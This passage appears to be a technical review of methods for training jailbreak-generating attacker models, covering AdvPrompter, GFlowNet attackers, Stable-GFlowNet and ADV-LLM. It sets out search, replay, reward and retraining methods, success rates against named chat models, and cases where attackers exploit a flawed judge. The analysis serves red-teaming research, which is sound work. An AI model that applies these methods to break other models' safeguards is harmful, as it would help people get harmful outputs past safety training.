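The search builds a suffix one token at a time. The attacker samples 48 candidates for the next token, and the target model's probabilities determine the loss for each. The search keeps four partial suffixes, sampled with a preference for low loss, and extends them the same way until they reach the length limit, then returns the best one. This requires access to the target model's probabilities but not its weights.

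The search considers only tokens that the attacker proposes, so its results depend on how good the attacker is. An untrained attacker proposes ordinary continuations of the request, and few of these lower the loss much. Fine-tuning makes useful tokens more probable, so more of them appear among the 48 candidates. Paulus and colleagues compared the search with AutoDAN, a slower search attack from 2023 that also produces readable text. Early in training, AdvPrompter's search found suffixes that scored worse on the objective than AutoDAN's, but later it matched or beat AutoDAN.

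The same dependence can limit the search. If the attacker learns to assign almost no probability to a useful token, the search will hardly ever try it.

### What the replay buffer keeps

Each round of search covers eight requests, and the suffixes it finds go into a replay buffer that holds up to 256. The attacker then makes eight training updates on batches drawn from the buffer. If these batches also contain eight suffixes each, the attacker trains on 64 examples for every eight new ones, so it gets much more training out of each search. Paulus and colleagues also expect the buffer to help maintain diversity.

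The buffer prioritizes suffixes that made the target model comply, then suffixes with a low loss. Priority can affect which suffixes stay in the buffer, how often the attacker trains on them, or both. The ranking does not depend on how varied the suffixes are or how many requests they cover.

The buffer is small enough for this to matter. The training set has 312 requests, so ten passes over it yield 3,120 suffixes. The buffer can hold about 8% of these, which is less than one per request, so at least 56 requests have no suffix in the buffer at any time. AmpleGCG's training set had up to 200 suffixes for each request.

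Against an easy target model such as Vicuna-7B, most searches should soon succeed, and their ranking then depends on the loss. But losses on different requests are not really comparable, since some requests are harder than others. A suffix that barely worked on a hard request will tend to rank below one that worked comfortably on an easy request, although the attacker probably has more to learn from the hard request.

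Early searches rarely succeed against a hard target model such as Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the buffer fills with low-loss failures. Some of these may be poor examples, because Liao and Sun found that a suffix can have a very low loss and still lead straight to an apology. When a search finally succeeds, its suffix moves to the front of the buffer, and the attacker may train on it many times. This makes good use of a rare success, but it could also cause mode collapse. The attacker would write more suffixes like that one, and because the next search depends on the attacker's proposals, it would find similar suffixes and add them to the buffer.

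Old successes could also slow a collapse, because they come from earlier versions of the attacker and training on them may keep the current version from forgetting other kinds of attack. It is unclear which effect is stronger, because Paulus and colleagues did not isolate the buffer's contribution. Their ablations, experiments that vary one part of a method at a time, cover the number of attempts and the way of sampling from the attacker, but not the buffer's size, its order of priority, or what happens without it. It would be useful to reserve a place in the buffer for each request and see whether the attacker's suffixes become more varied.

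The attacker's suffixes show some signs of repetition. The attacker trained against Vicuna-7B succeeded on 33.4% of new requests at the first attempt. If attempts were independent and requests equally hard, ten attempts would succeed on 98%, but the measured rate was 87.5%, and further attempts added little. The gap may reflect repetition, though differences in difficulty between requests could also explain it. Among the published examples against Mistral-7B, however, three suffixes for the same request all open with the same sentence.

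### Results on new requests

The table shows the share of 104 AdvBench requests, held out from the attacker's training, on which each method succeeded within ten attempts. The figures are averages over three training runs, and the judge checks responses against a list of refusal phrases. The warm start is a round of training on earlier search results.

| Target model | AdvPrompter | AdvPrompter, warm start | Universal GCG | Universal AutoDAN |
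|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 87.5% | 85.6% | 82.7% | 84.9% |
| Vicuna-13B | 67.5% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 78.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 7.7% | 46.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.1% | 95.9% | 99.0% | 86.5% |
| Falcon-7B | 98.1% | 98.3% | 90.2% | 90.3% |
| Pythia-12B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

AdvPrompter did best on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Falcon-7B, but universal GCG beat it on Vicuna-13B and, by a small margin, on Mistral-7B. On Vicuna-7B, its lead over universal AutoDAN was fewer than three requests, which could easily be chance. With only one attempt on that model, universal AutoDAN scored 63.2% and AdvPrompter 33.4%.

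Extra attempts take much less time with AdvPrompter than with universal suffixes. Paulus and colleagues count a new search of about six hours for each additional universal suffix. But this overstates the time the universal method needs, since Liao and Sun collected 257 good suffixes from a single six-hour run.

The large lead on Llama-2-7B-Chat also depends on an unusually weak baseline. Universal GCG broke only 2.1% of requests here, even with ten attempts. In Liao and Sun's test, a single universal suffix broke 39% of AdvBench requests on the same target model, and Zou and colleagues reported 84%. Different search settings or instructions to the target model might explain the gap. Because of this gap, and because AmpleGCG's 99% took 200 attempts, it would be unwise to compare that figure directly with AdvPrompter's 46.1%.

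AdvPrompter also transferred better to commercial models than the two universal methods did. An attacker trained against Vicuna-13B succeeded on more requests against the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4, even with only one attempt per request.

### The warm start

For the warm start, Paulus and colleagues first ran their search against Vicuna-13B on all the training requests. They fine-tuned the attacker on the results for ten passes, then alternated between search and training as usual against the actual target model. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the warm start raised success within ten attempts from 7.7% to 46.1%, or from about 8 requests to 48. Success at the first attempt rose from 1.0% to 12.5%.

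This is likely because the search needs some promising proposals to start. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, an untrained attacker proposes very little that works, so the buffer contains few successes to learn from. The warm start mattered much less for the other target models, which are easier to attack. It added seven points on Vicuna-13B and changed results on the others by less than two.

It is a little surprising that suffixes from Vicuna helped, because the AmpleGCG generator trained only on Vicuna suffixes failed to break Llama-2-7B-Chat on any request. But AdvPrompter goes on to search against Llama-2-7B-Chat itself, so the Vicuna suffixes only need to be a better starting point than ordinary text.

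The extra training is probably not the main reason for the gain, though it could explain some of it, since the attacker without a warm start did not get ten additional passes. That attacker succeeded on 17.6% of its training requests but only 7.7% of new ones, so more passes over the same requests might mostly have made it overfit. With a warm start, the rates were 48.4% and 46.1%. The suffixes also became less readable, with their perplexity rising from 87 to 159.

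### Why reinforcement learning failed here

Paulus and colleagues also tried training the attacker with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The attacker wrote a complete suffix and received a reward that rose as the loss fell. The attacker learned to attack Vicuna-7B on a single request, but when they trained it on the full set of requests, its success rate did not improve.

AdvPrompter suggests two reasons: the attacker has to choose among 32,000 tokens at each position, and few suffixes succeed. The second reason seems incomplete, because a reward based on the loss also gives some information about failed suffixes.

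The amount of feedback may matter more. PPO received one score for each complete suffix, while AdvPrompter's search scores up to 5,616 partial suffixes for each suffix it returns. Going by the published settings, PPO received about 12,500 scores over 40 passes through the training set, and AdvPrompter received up to 17.5 million over ten. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general, and reinforcement learning also produced the attacker that defeated circuit breakers.

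### A stricter judge and a more modest abstract

Paulus and colleagues found errors of both kinds in the results from the phrase list. In one false success, the suffix changed the meaning of a request about cyberbullying, and the target model explained how to recognize and prevent cyberbullying. Readable suffixes may be especially likely to cause this error, since the target model can interpret them as part of the request.

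The researchers rescored the attacks on Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B with StrongREJECT, a judge that uses GPT-4 to rate each reply from 0 to 1. AdvPrompter's result for ten attempts fell from 87.5% to 72.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 96.1% to 85.5% on Mistral-7B. The lower figures are not quite success rates, because they are averages of the best score for each request and include partial scores, such as about 0.5 for a reply in the form of a story or joke.

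The methods rank in the same order under the phrase list and the stricter judge, StrongREJECT, at ten attempts but not at one, although Paulus and colleagues conclude that the order is unchanged. At the first attempt on Mistral-7B, AdvPrompter beat universal GCG by 54.3% to 46.2% under the phrase list but lost by 35.1% to 41.4% under StrongREJECT. On Vicuna-7B, universal GCG's lead at the first attempt grew from 3 points to 23 under StrongREJECT. The rescoring did not include Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the 46.1% depends entirely on the phrase list.

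Paulus and colleagues made more modest claims in the abstract of the ICML paper than in that of the first version. In April 2024, they described their AdvBench results as state-of-the-art and their attacker as about 800 times faster than existing search methods. In the ICML version, they call the results "highly competitive" on AdvBench and HarmBench, and say only that the attacker writes prompts "in seconds". The new wording fits the table better, since AdvPrompter leads on three of the six target models, ties on one and trails on two.

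### The break-even point with real numbers

Training took an average of 16 hours and 12 minutes, or 972 minutes, for target models with 7 billion parameters. A search for one request took 20.6 minutes with GCG and 22.9 minutes with AutoDAN. The trained attacker needs only a second or two per attack, which hardly affects the result, so the break-even formula gives

n* ≈ 972 / 20.6 ≈ 47 for GCG,

n* ≈ 972 / 22.9 ≈ 42 for AutoDAN.

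After 42 to 47 requests, training the attacker has saved more elapsed time than it took. The 16 hours include the searches that supplied its training data.

The comparison is less favorable to AdvPrompter when the number of processors is counted. Paulus and colleagues used two A100 processors, one for the attacker and one for the target model. GCG has no attacker model, so it can run on one. If the searches used a single processor, the break-even point in processor time doubles to between 85 and 94 requests. A single processor seems plausible for GCG, because Liao and Sun's searches against Vicuna-7B took about 20 minutes each on one A100.

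Liao and Sun's searches against Llama-2-7B-Chat took 73 minutes each, which makes an attacker model more attractive. But AdvPrompter needs a warm start against this model, and C_train should include it. Paulus and colleagues' code saves the suffixes found in each pass so that a later run can start from them. Even if those suffixes came from a complete earlier run against Vicuna-13B, which takes 20 hours on two processors, and C_train included that run, AdvPrompter's total compute would match GCG's after about 60 requests.

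AdvPrompter trains quickly because its search is fast. It ran 3,120 searches in 16 hours, or less than 19 seconds each, including fine-tuning. The same number of GCG searches would take more than 1,000 hours. A large part of the time saved therefore comes from the faster search, and the rest comes from having a trained attacker. If the alternative were a 19-second search for each request, the attacker would have to handle more than 3,000 requests to save as much time as its training took. However, the search works that well only because a trained attacker guides it.

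In the body of the paper, Paulus and colleagues attribute the 800-fold speed-up to the search step, but these timings suggest that it applies to the trained attacker. AutoDAN takes 22.9 minutes, and dividing that by 800 gives 1.7 seconds, which matches the time the trained attacker takes to write a suffix. The search is closer to 70 times faster than AutoDAN.

All these break-even points hold only if a generated attack is as good as a searched one. On Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded on 99.1% of requests with one searched suffix each, while AdvPrompter succeeded on 87.5% even with ten attempts. A tester could try AdvPrompter first and run GCG only on the requests where it fails. In processor time, this raises the break-even point against GCG from 94 requests to about 108. On Llama-2-7B-Chat without a warm start, the figure would be about 345, because AdvPrompter would save few searches.

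The attacker can speed up the remaining searches too. Paulus and colleagues modified AutoDAN to choose among tokens proposed by the trained attacker instead of selecting candidates with the target model's gradients. In a test on 20 requests, the modified search was about ten times faster than the original and succeeded at least as often.

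## GFlowNet attackers: exploring first, then retraining on the archive

Reinforcement learning can train an attacker model without stored search results. The attacker writes a prompt, a judge scores the target model's reply, and training makes high-scoring prompts more likely. But an attacker trained this way is prone to mode collapse, where it keeps writing the same few attacks.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) proposed a two-stage method in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*. The attacker first explores as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which aims to write each attack with probability proportional to its reward. Lee and colleagues then discard this explorer and train a fresh copy of the initial attacker on the best prompts the explorer found.

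### Why a reward maximizer repeats itself

If one attack earns a reward of 0.9 and another earns 0.6, the highest average reward comes from always using the first. Attackers can also narrow when rewards are equal. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze an idealized learner that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes. For two outcomes i and j with probabilities p_i and p_j, they find that

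d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j,

where a is an outcome's advantage, its reward minus the current average. Suppose attacks A and B both earn 0.9, the attacker writes A 30% of the time and B 20% of the time, and everything else fails. The average reward is 0.45, so both attacks have an advantage of 0.45. But A's term is 0.135 and B's is 0.09, so A pulls ahead although it is no better. The attacker simply writes A more often, so training reinforces it more often.

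The usual countermeasure is to penalize the attacker for drifting from its initial model. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) explains that this penalty in theory leaves some probability on every attack, but that in practice algorithms such as PPO can stop exploring too early or increase reward by reducing variety.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured this loss of variety in three training runs. The attacker was rewarded only for success, with a weak penalty for drift, while the target model was also learning to refuse. Tava converted attacks into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured the average distance between attacks on the same request. By the end, this distance had fallen by 37% to 39%, while success at the first attempt had risen from at most 4% to between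 58% and 85%. Part of the fall occurred because the attacks grew longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Among attacks of similar length, the fall was 28% to 32%.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced GFlowNets for problems such as designing molecules, where a laboratory wants a varied batch of promising candidates. An ideal GFlowNet samples candidates in proportion to their rewards. If only two attacks existed, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, it would write the first 60% of the time and the second 40%.

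In general, the probability of an attack x should be R(x) / Z, where R(x) is its reward and Z, the normalizing constant, is the sum of the rewards of all possible attacks. Lee and colleagues train toward this with the trajectory-balance loss:

L(x) = (log Z + log p_θ(x) − log R(x))².

In the example, Z is 1.5. If the attacker writes the first attack 80% of the time, Z × p is 1.2, which is above the reward of 0.9, so training lowers that probability. For the second attack, Z × p is 0.3, which is below the reward of 0.6, so training raises its probability. The loss is zero for both attacks when their probabilities are 60% and 40%. With real text, there are too many possible prompts to add up all their rewards, so training learns log Z along with the attacker.

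The GFlowNet loss applies to any text, whether or not the current attacker wrote it, so training can reuse old attacks from a replay buffer. PPO has to learn from recent output.

However, a GFlowNet samples individual texts, not kinds of attack, in proportion to their reward. If one kind has 1,000 wordings with a reward of 0.6 each, and another has ten with a reward of 0.9 each, an ideal GFlowNet draws over 98% of its samples from the first kind. Its attacks can therefore look repetitive to a tester even when it matches its target distribution perfectly.

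The reward that Lee and colleagues use also differs from a plain success score:

R(x) = s(x)^(1/β) × p_0(x)^(1/γ).

Here s(x) is the judge's harmfulness score, combined over five replies from the target model, and p_0(x) is the probability of the prompt under the initial attacker, which is higher for natural text. The paper sets β = 0.1, which raises the score to the tenth power. If two prompts have the same p_0 but score 0.9 and 0.6, the attacker should then sample them about 98% and 2% of the time, relative to each other, which is close to always choosing the higher-scoring one. A larger β gives more variety, but more of the sampled prompts fail.

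### Exploring, filtering and starting again

The attacker in these experiments is GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. Lee and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 3,003 harmful prompts. It writes whole prompts instead of adding suffixes to given requests.

During exploration, each training example has an even chance of being a new prompt or one from the replay buffer. The attacker writes some of the new prompts with more or less randomness than usual, to widen the search. A new prompt also enters a permanent archive if its harmfulness score is above 0.7 and its log-probability under the initial attacker is above −100. Exploration produces about 320,000 new prompts under the published settings. When the target was Llama-2-7B-Chat, 9,021 prompts (less than 3%) entered the archive.

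The second stage is ordinary fine-tuning on the archive, starting again from the initial attacker. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it took 1 hour and 58 minutes, or 4.5% of the total time, after almost 42 hours of exploration.

Retraining on the archive after exploring makes the result less sensitive to the reward settings, because the reward only has to guide the search. Lee and colleagues give an example of two prompts with nearly the same harmfulness score but log-probabilities of about −26 and −83. Under the reward formula, the explorer should write the first more than 10^24 times as often as the second. But both pass the filter, and fine-tuning gives them equal weight.

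The archive also preserves attacks that the explorer found early and later stopped generating, because it keeps everything above the thresholds, unlike AdvPrompter's small buffer. Restarting from the initial attacker, which has not lost any variety to exploration, could help because the final explorer may have narrowed to a few kinds of attack, and continuing from it could preserve that narrowness. This reasoning is plausible, but the ablations do not vary the starting model, so it is unclear how much the restart contributes.

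Fine-tuning passes over the 9,021 prompts about 227 times. That may be enough for the attacker to memorize many of them. If it does, some of the variety in its output comes from repeating prompts in the archive.

### What the second stage added

For the main transfer test, Lee and colleagues trained attackers against Gemma-2b-it and tried 1,024 prompts from each on other models. The table shows the share of prompts that led to a reply that Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, classified as harmful. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the PPO attacker's reward includes a bonus for prompts unlike its earlier ones.

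| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-70B | Gemma-7b-it | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| PPO with novelty bonus | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, exploration only | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% | 14.7% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet, then retraining | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% | 67.8% | 66.6% |

REINFORCE wrote almost the same prompt every time, so its row largely shows whether that one prompt happened to work on each model. The PPO attacker's prompts varied widely, but none worked.

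The GFlowNet's exploration was valuable mainly for the archive it produced. Retraining on that archive raised success on Gemma-2b-it from 11.6% to 85.2%. On nine of the ten models in the full transfer test, the GFlowNet without retraining did worse than GPT-2 given five sample attacks to imitate.

Two ablations support this view. In the first, Lee and colleagues varied β between 0.01 and 1. The explorer alone lost much of either its diversity or its success, while the retrained attacker kept both. In the second, they tried to build the archive with PPO against Llama-2-7B-Chat, but PPO found no prompts that passed the filter, leaving nothing to retrain on. With the GFlowNet's archive, the retrained attacker succeeded on 62.7% of prompts. Retraining therefore needs a first stage that finds prompts that pass the filter, though this result doesn't show that only a GFlowNet can do so.

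Prompts from an attacker trained against Llama-2-7B-Chat also succeeded 65% of the time on GPT-4o. This rate is not comparable with AmpleGCG-Plus's 18% on GPT-4o, because a GFlowNet attacker generates its own requests and can drift toward milder ones that the target will answer. One published success is a garbled request for a plan to save something from a casino.

When Lee and colleagues used a hate-speech classifier for the reward, the attacker learned to write prompts that Llama-2-7B-Chat plainly refused. The classifier scored these exchanges as harmful anyway, at 0.72 to 0.96 in the published examples, while Llama Guard scored them at 0.02 or less. They switched to Llama Guard for models with safety training, but it then served as both the reward and the final judge, so the success rates may include false positives that the attacker learned to exploit.

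The archive can also make it quicker to attack a new target model. Lee and colleagues took the prompts found against Gemma-2b-it, rescored them on five other models, filtered them again, and repeated only the retraining stage. The resulting attacks succeeded much more often than direct transfer. Reusing the archive this way helps with the break-even problem when a developer releases a new version, although the filter can only select from prompts found against the old one.

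The method still works on somewhat newer models. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026) applied both stages to Gemma3-4b, a small open model from 2025. The success rate rose from 8% after the initial fine-tuning to 79%, and the average similarity between prompts fell from 0.62 to 0.54. The paper does not give separate results for the two stages.

### Removing the normalizing constant

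Exploration remains the unstable part of the method. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the instability to the learned estimate of Z. If that estimate is too low, log Z + log p_θ(x) − log R(x) tends to be negative, and training raises the probability of whatever the attacker has written, good or bad. If it is too high, training lowers the probability of even good attacks. Over many samples these errors would largely cancel, because raising some probabilities lowers others, but in small batches they add a lot of noise.

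The judge adds more noise because the same prompt can earn different rewards when the target model's replies vary. This disturbs both the attacker and the estimate of Z. Judges also tend to score gibberish at about 0.2 to 0.3, so an attacker that hasn't found higher-scoring prompts can drift toward producing it.

Stable-GFlowNet compares attacks in pairs. Write f(x) = log p_θ(x) − log R(x). For two attacks, the loss is

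L(x_1, x_2) = (f(x_1) − f(x_2))².

At the optimum, f(x) equals −log Z for every attack, so subtracting one attack's value from another's cancels the constant. In the earlier example, training only needs to make the first attack 1.5 times as likely as the second. The loss is zero for all pairs only if each attack's probability is proportional to its reward, so the ideal attacker is the same as before.

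To reduce the effect of noise, Kwon and colleagues skip pairs of attacks with similar rewards, which in their main setting means rewards that differ by a factor of less than about 1.65. A pair with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 would be skipped, so training would balance those two attacks only indirectly, by comparing each with other attacks.

They also replace the factor p_0(x) with a fluency filter. It averages the log-probabilities of a prompt's seven least likely tokens and removes almost all the reward if the average is too low. Prompts that pass face no further penalty for being long or unusual. Unlike the similar archive filter of Lee and colleagues, this one acts during exploration.

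Kwon and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to attack the chat version of the same model. They sampled 1,024 prompts, grouped similar successful ones together, and counted each group as one unique attack. More than 90% of the prompts succeeded for all three methods tested, but Stable-GFlowNet found 134 unique attacks on average, compared with 18 for a standard GFlowNet and 3 for PPO.

| Loss | Fluency term in the reward | Unique attacks |
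|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | Initial model's probability | 14 |
| Pairwise | Initial model's probability | 20 |
| Trajectory balance | Filter | 67 |
| Batch mean instead of log Z | Filter | 106 |
| Batch median instead of log Z | Filter | 110 |
| Pairwise | Filter | 108 |
| Pairwise, skipping similar rewards | Filter | 121 |

The fluency filter alone raised the count from 14 to 67, while the pairwise loss alone raised it only to 20. With the filter in place, removing the learned constant added about 40 more, and replacing it with a simple batch average worked as well as comparing pairs. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this, and Bartoldson and colleagues had already used a batch estimate for the same purpose. The advantage of the pairwise form is that training can skip pairs with similar rewards. Skipping them added 13 unique attacks, but the full method's count had a standard deviation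 of 13 across three runs, so the gain could be chance.

Kwon and colleagues describe their baseline as trajectory balance with a replay buffer, apparently without the second stage, which had made the largest difference in the earlier experiments. The comparison of 134 with 18 therefore does not show that Stable-GFlowNet beats the full method of Lee and colleagues. Retraining on an archive from Stable-GFlowNet would be a natural next test.

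Stable-GFlowNet's lead also shrinks on some other models. On gpt-oss-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, Stable-GFlowNet found 90 unique attacks, the standard GFlowNet found 6, and a model that was only given example attacks in its prompt found 78. The gap between 90 and 78 is well within the variation between Stable-GFlowNet's runs.

### Different weaknesses or only different wording

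Measures of diversity can rank the same attackers quite differently. The table uses results from Kwon and colleagues, who also tested Jailbreak-R1, an 8-billion-parameter attacker trained by reinforcement learning across eight models.

| Attacker | Success rate | Unique attacks | Average embedding distance | Harm categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model given example attacks | 2.5% | 21 | 0.72 | 3 |
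| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 | 0.80 | 7 |
| Standard GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 | 0.33 | 4 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 | 0.48 | 7 |

The count of unique attacks favors attackers that succeed often. Jailbreak-R1 had only about 75 successes, but nearly all were distinct. Stable-GFlowNet's roughly 950 successes fell into 134 groups. If Jailbreak-R1 wrote twice as many prompts, it might find more unique attacks than Stable-GFlowNet, so the ranking depends on how many attempts a tester can make.

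Average embedding distance has the opposite bias, because it can be high even when no attack succeeds. In the experiment against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the PPO attacker scored 0.85 with no successes, and the retrained GFlowNet attacker scored 0.68. Even among successful attacks, distance may reflect superficial differences. *AutoPI* (2026) warns that surface edits can inflate it, and Tava notes that paraphrases of one template can get past a near-duplicate check.

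*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) argues that prompts can have varied embeddings without varying in attack style or type of harm. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Active Attacks*. Their GFlowNet attacker produced prompts with fairly high embedding distances, but the prompts were concentrated in a few categories, and several examples asked in different words how to find someone's home address. They therefore measure how often two prompts fall into different harm categories. *ASPIRE* (2026), which tests AI agents with malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, uses essentially the same statistic under the name Gini-Simpson index.

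Harm categories mostly describe what an attacker asks for, but a target model's weakness may lie in how the attacker asks. If the model answers anything framed as fiction, ten fictional requests on ten topics may expose only one weakness, while five different methods used on a single topic could expose five. *ASPIRE* handles this by also counting attack methods and the places where the instructions were hidden. *AutoPI*, which tests the same kind of attack, replaces each attack's goal with a placeholder before measuring distance, so that it measures only differences in delivery.

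A more direct test of diversity is to train the target model to refuse one set of attacks and see whether another set still works. Yun and colleagues used this idea to guide exploration. After each round, they trained the target to refuse the attacks found so far, then restarted the attacker with an empty replay buffer. The final attacker learned from the prompts of every round. Its attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a target trained to refuse an ordinary GFlowNet's attacks. In the reverse test, the ordinary GFlowNet succeeded only 0.07% of the time. This is good evidence that the extra rounds found weaknesses the ordinary GFlowNet missed. The test can understate diversity, because a target that learns to refuse too broadly will block unrelated attacks.

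## ADV-LLM and GASP: learning from the attacker's own successes

ADV-LLM, an attacker model that Sun and colleagues described in October 2024, learns almost entirely from its own output. In each of five rounds, the model generates suffixes, a filter keeps the ones that work, and fine-tuning on these improves the next batch. Unlike AmpleGCG, ADV-LLM needs no stored collection of GCG suffixes, but its results depend on which of its own successes it trains on and how often.

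### Five rounds of sampling and retraining

AdvPrompter needed a warm start to find enough successes against a well-defended target model. Sun and colleagues begin every suffix with a short hand-written text and score an agreeing opening that is closer to the target model's usual style. Before any search, these changes lower the average loss from 2.2 to 0.7 on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 3.1 to 0.5 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The search then has far fewer possibilities to explore because it only has to extend an already promising suffix. Part of the drop comes from scoring an easier opening, so the figures before and after are not strictly comparable. The paper doesn't report how often the starting text succeeds on its own.

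Each round covers all 520 AdvBench requests. The attacker extends a suffix one token at a time, and the search keeps the eight versions with the lowest loss. Calculating the loss requires the target model's probabilities but not its gradients. Once the suffixes reach 30 tokens, the target model answers the request with each of the eight attached, at every length up to 40. A suffix enters the training set if the answer contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals.

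The sampling temperature, which controls how random the attacker's choices are, falls from 3.0 in the first round to about 2.1, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.0 in the next four. A token that is 100 times as likely as another at a temperature of 1 is less than five times as likely at a temperature of 3. The first round therefore searches widely, and later rounds concentrate on what has worked.

Training ADV-LLM takes 1.5 to 2 days on eight A100 processors, or 288 to 384 processor-hours. Sun and colleagues compare the lower figure with an estimated 636 hours for AmpleGCG's data collection, at two hours for each of 318 requests. Liao and Sun's own timings for AmpleGCG imply 543 hours, which is still more than ADV-LLM needs. AdvPrompter needs much less, about 32 processor-hours against a 7-billion-parameter target model, or about 72 with a full warm start. ADV-LLM takes less compute than running GCG for two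 hours on each request once there are more than 144 to 192 requests.

### What a growing training set keeps

In every round, Sun and colleagues fine-tune the current attacker on all the successes so far. If they used only the newest ones, the attacker might forget older ways of breaking requests, even though every round returns to the same 520 requests and would supply fresh examples for each one it could break. Its output would probably also narrow from round to round, because each new batch comes from the current attacker at a lower temperature than the last. Old successes could slow this mode collapse, as with AdvPrompter's replay buffer, and here the earliest rounds also sampled most widely.

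The drawback is that the model trains more on old successes than on new ones. Fine-tuning uses the first round's suffixes five times and the last round's only once. If every round found the same number of suffixes, the first would supply a third of all training examples and the last a fifteenth. The imbalance should be smaller on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where early successes are rarer, but early suffixes could dominate on Vicuna-7B, where a single round often suffices.

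The imbalance between requests can be much larger. An easy request can contribute 88 suffixes per round, eight at each of eleven lengths, or 440 over five rounds. Many of these differ only by an extra token at the end. A hard request that the attacker first breaks in the last round might contribute one. If each round of fine-tuning makes one pass over all the data collected so far, the attacker trains on the easy request 1,320 times and on the hard one once. AmpleGCG limited each request to 200 suffixes, but the published procedure for ADV-LLM has no limit.

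The training set also accumulates mistakes. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their phrase list lets in suffixes that don't work, and any such suffix from the first round stays in the set for all five. This may be a particular problem at high temperatures, where the suffixes are closest to gibberish. Rechecking the stored suffixes with a stricter judge would be an obvious improvement.

Another option is to restart from the original model and train once on all the collected suffixes, as Lee and colleagues did with their GFlowNet archive. Every suffix would then get the same number of training passes, no matter when the attacker found it, although easy requests would still have more suffixes. Sun and colleagues did not compare any of these options, so it is unclear how much cumulative retraining helped ADV-LLM.

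### Evidence on forgetting from other language models

Several experiments from 2026 tested similar choices on language models learning ordinary tasks. None involved attackers, so they are only indirect evidence here.

The closest match is *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, by Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026). They collected the successful outputs from reinforcement-learning runs on logic, mathematics and coding problems, then trained two copies of the original model on them, one in the order the run produced them and the other in random order. The data were identical, so any difference came from the order.

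To measure forgetting, they compared the model's success rate on each problem with its best earlier rate. If m(q, t) is the success rate on problem q at time t, the unrecovered loss is

F(t) = average over q of [max over s ≤ t of m(q, s) − m(q, t)].

Forgetting can be large even while average performance improves, because gains on some problems can hide losses on others. Training in the original order led to more forgetting than training in random order in all six combinations of model and task. For Llama-3.2-3B on coding, the unrecovered loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 in random order. The model solved 71.2% of problems at least once in 64 attempts with the original order, and 77.6% with random order. This measure corresponds to an attacker's ASR@64, so forgetting might matter most for the rare attacks that only appear after many attempts.

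An attacker cannot mix in successes it has not found yet, but it can replay old ones. When Shen and colleagues added earlier successes to the ordered training, forgetting fell and success within 64 attempts rose in all six cases, though success at the first attempt fell in three. Their replay picked a problem at random and then one of its stored solutions, so a problem with 440 solutions came up no more often than a problem with one. ADV-LLM could use the same rule to keep easy requests from dominating its training data.

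Replay can also use new outputs instead of stored ones. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on eight tasks in sequence. Before each new task, the current model answered some old prompts again, and its best answers were added to the next training set. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, performance on earlier tasks fell by an average of 13.9 points without replay, 4.3 with stored reference answers and 2.3 with the model's own answers. Replaying the model's low-scoring answers was worse than replaying the reference answers, so the benefit depends on selecting good answers as well as on using the model's own.

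ADV-LLM already does something similar, because the current attacker writes new suffixes for every old request in each round. This should help it keep breaking those requests, but unlike a stored archive, it cannot bring back a kind of attack that the attacker no longer writes. The comparison by Chen and colleagues does not show which approach is better for an attacker, since their stored answers were reference solutions and not the model's own earlier successes.

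Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, avoided this problem by saving a copy of the model before each new stage of training and sampling replay data from the copy. This nearly eliminated forgetting, except when the model had too little spare capacity to learn new material without losing some of the old. Most of their models had 46 million parameters or fewer, and the largest had about a billion. An attacker with 7 or 8 billion parameters that learns only to write short suffixes probably has enough capacity, but this is a guess. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger model whose developers combined stored and self-generated replay, so the two can work together in practice.

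### Dropping the easy requests

One experiment did vary the training data of an attacker that learns from its own successes. *ProAdvPrompter* (Di, He and colleagues, 2025) starts with AdvPrompter's search and then switches to a loop much like ADV-LLM's. In each of five rounds, the attacker writes suffixes without guidance from the search, and the successful ones become training data. But a filter drops any request that has more than five or six successful suffixes in a round. This leaves only about 100 examples, mostly for the harder requests.

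On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Di and colleagues compared this filter with two alternatives: continuing to train on all the successful suffixes, and training a fresh attacker on all of them. The filtered version had the highest success rate within ten attempts, on both the training requests and 104 held-out ones. Continuing without the filter did about as well as starting afresh, or worse. This supports the concern that easy successes crowd out useful ones. But the evidence is limited because all three versions scored above roughly 80% when judged by a phrase list, and a single held-out request changes the score by about one percentage point.

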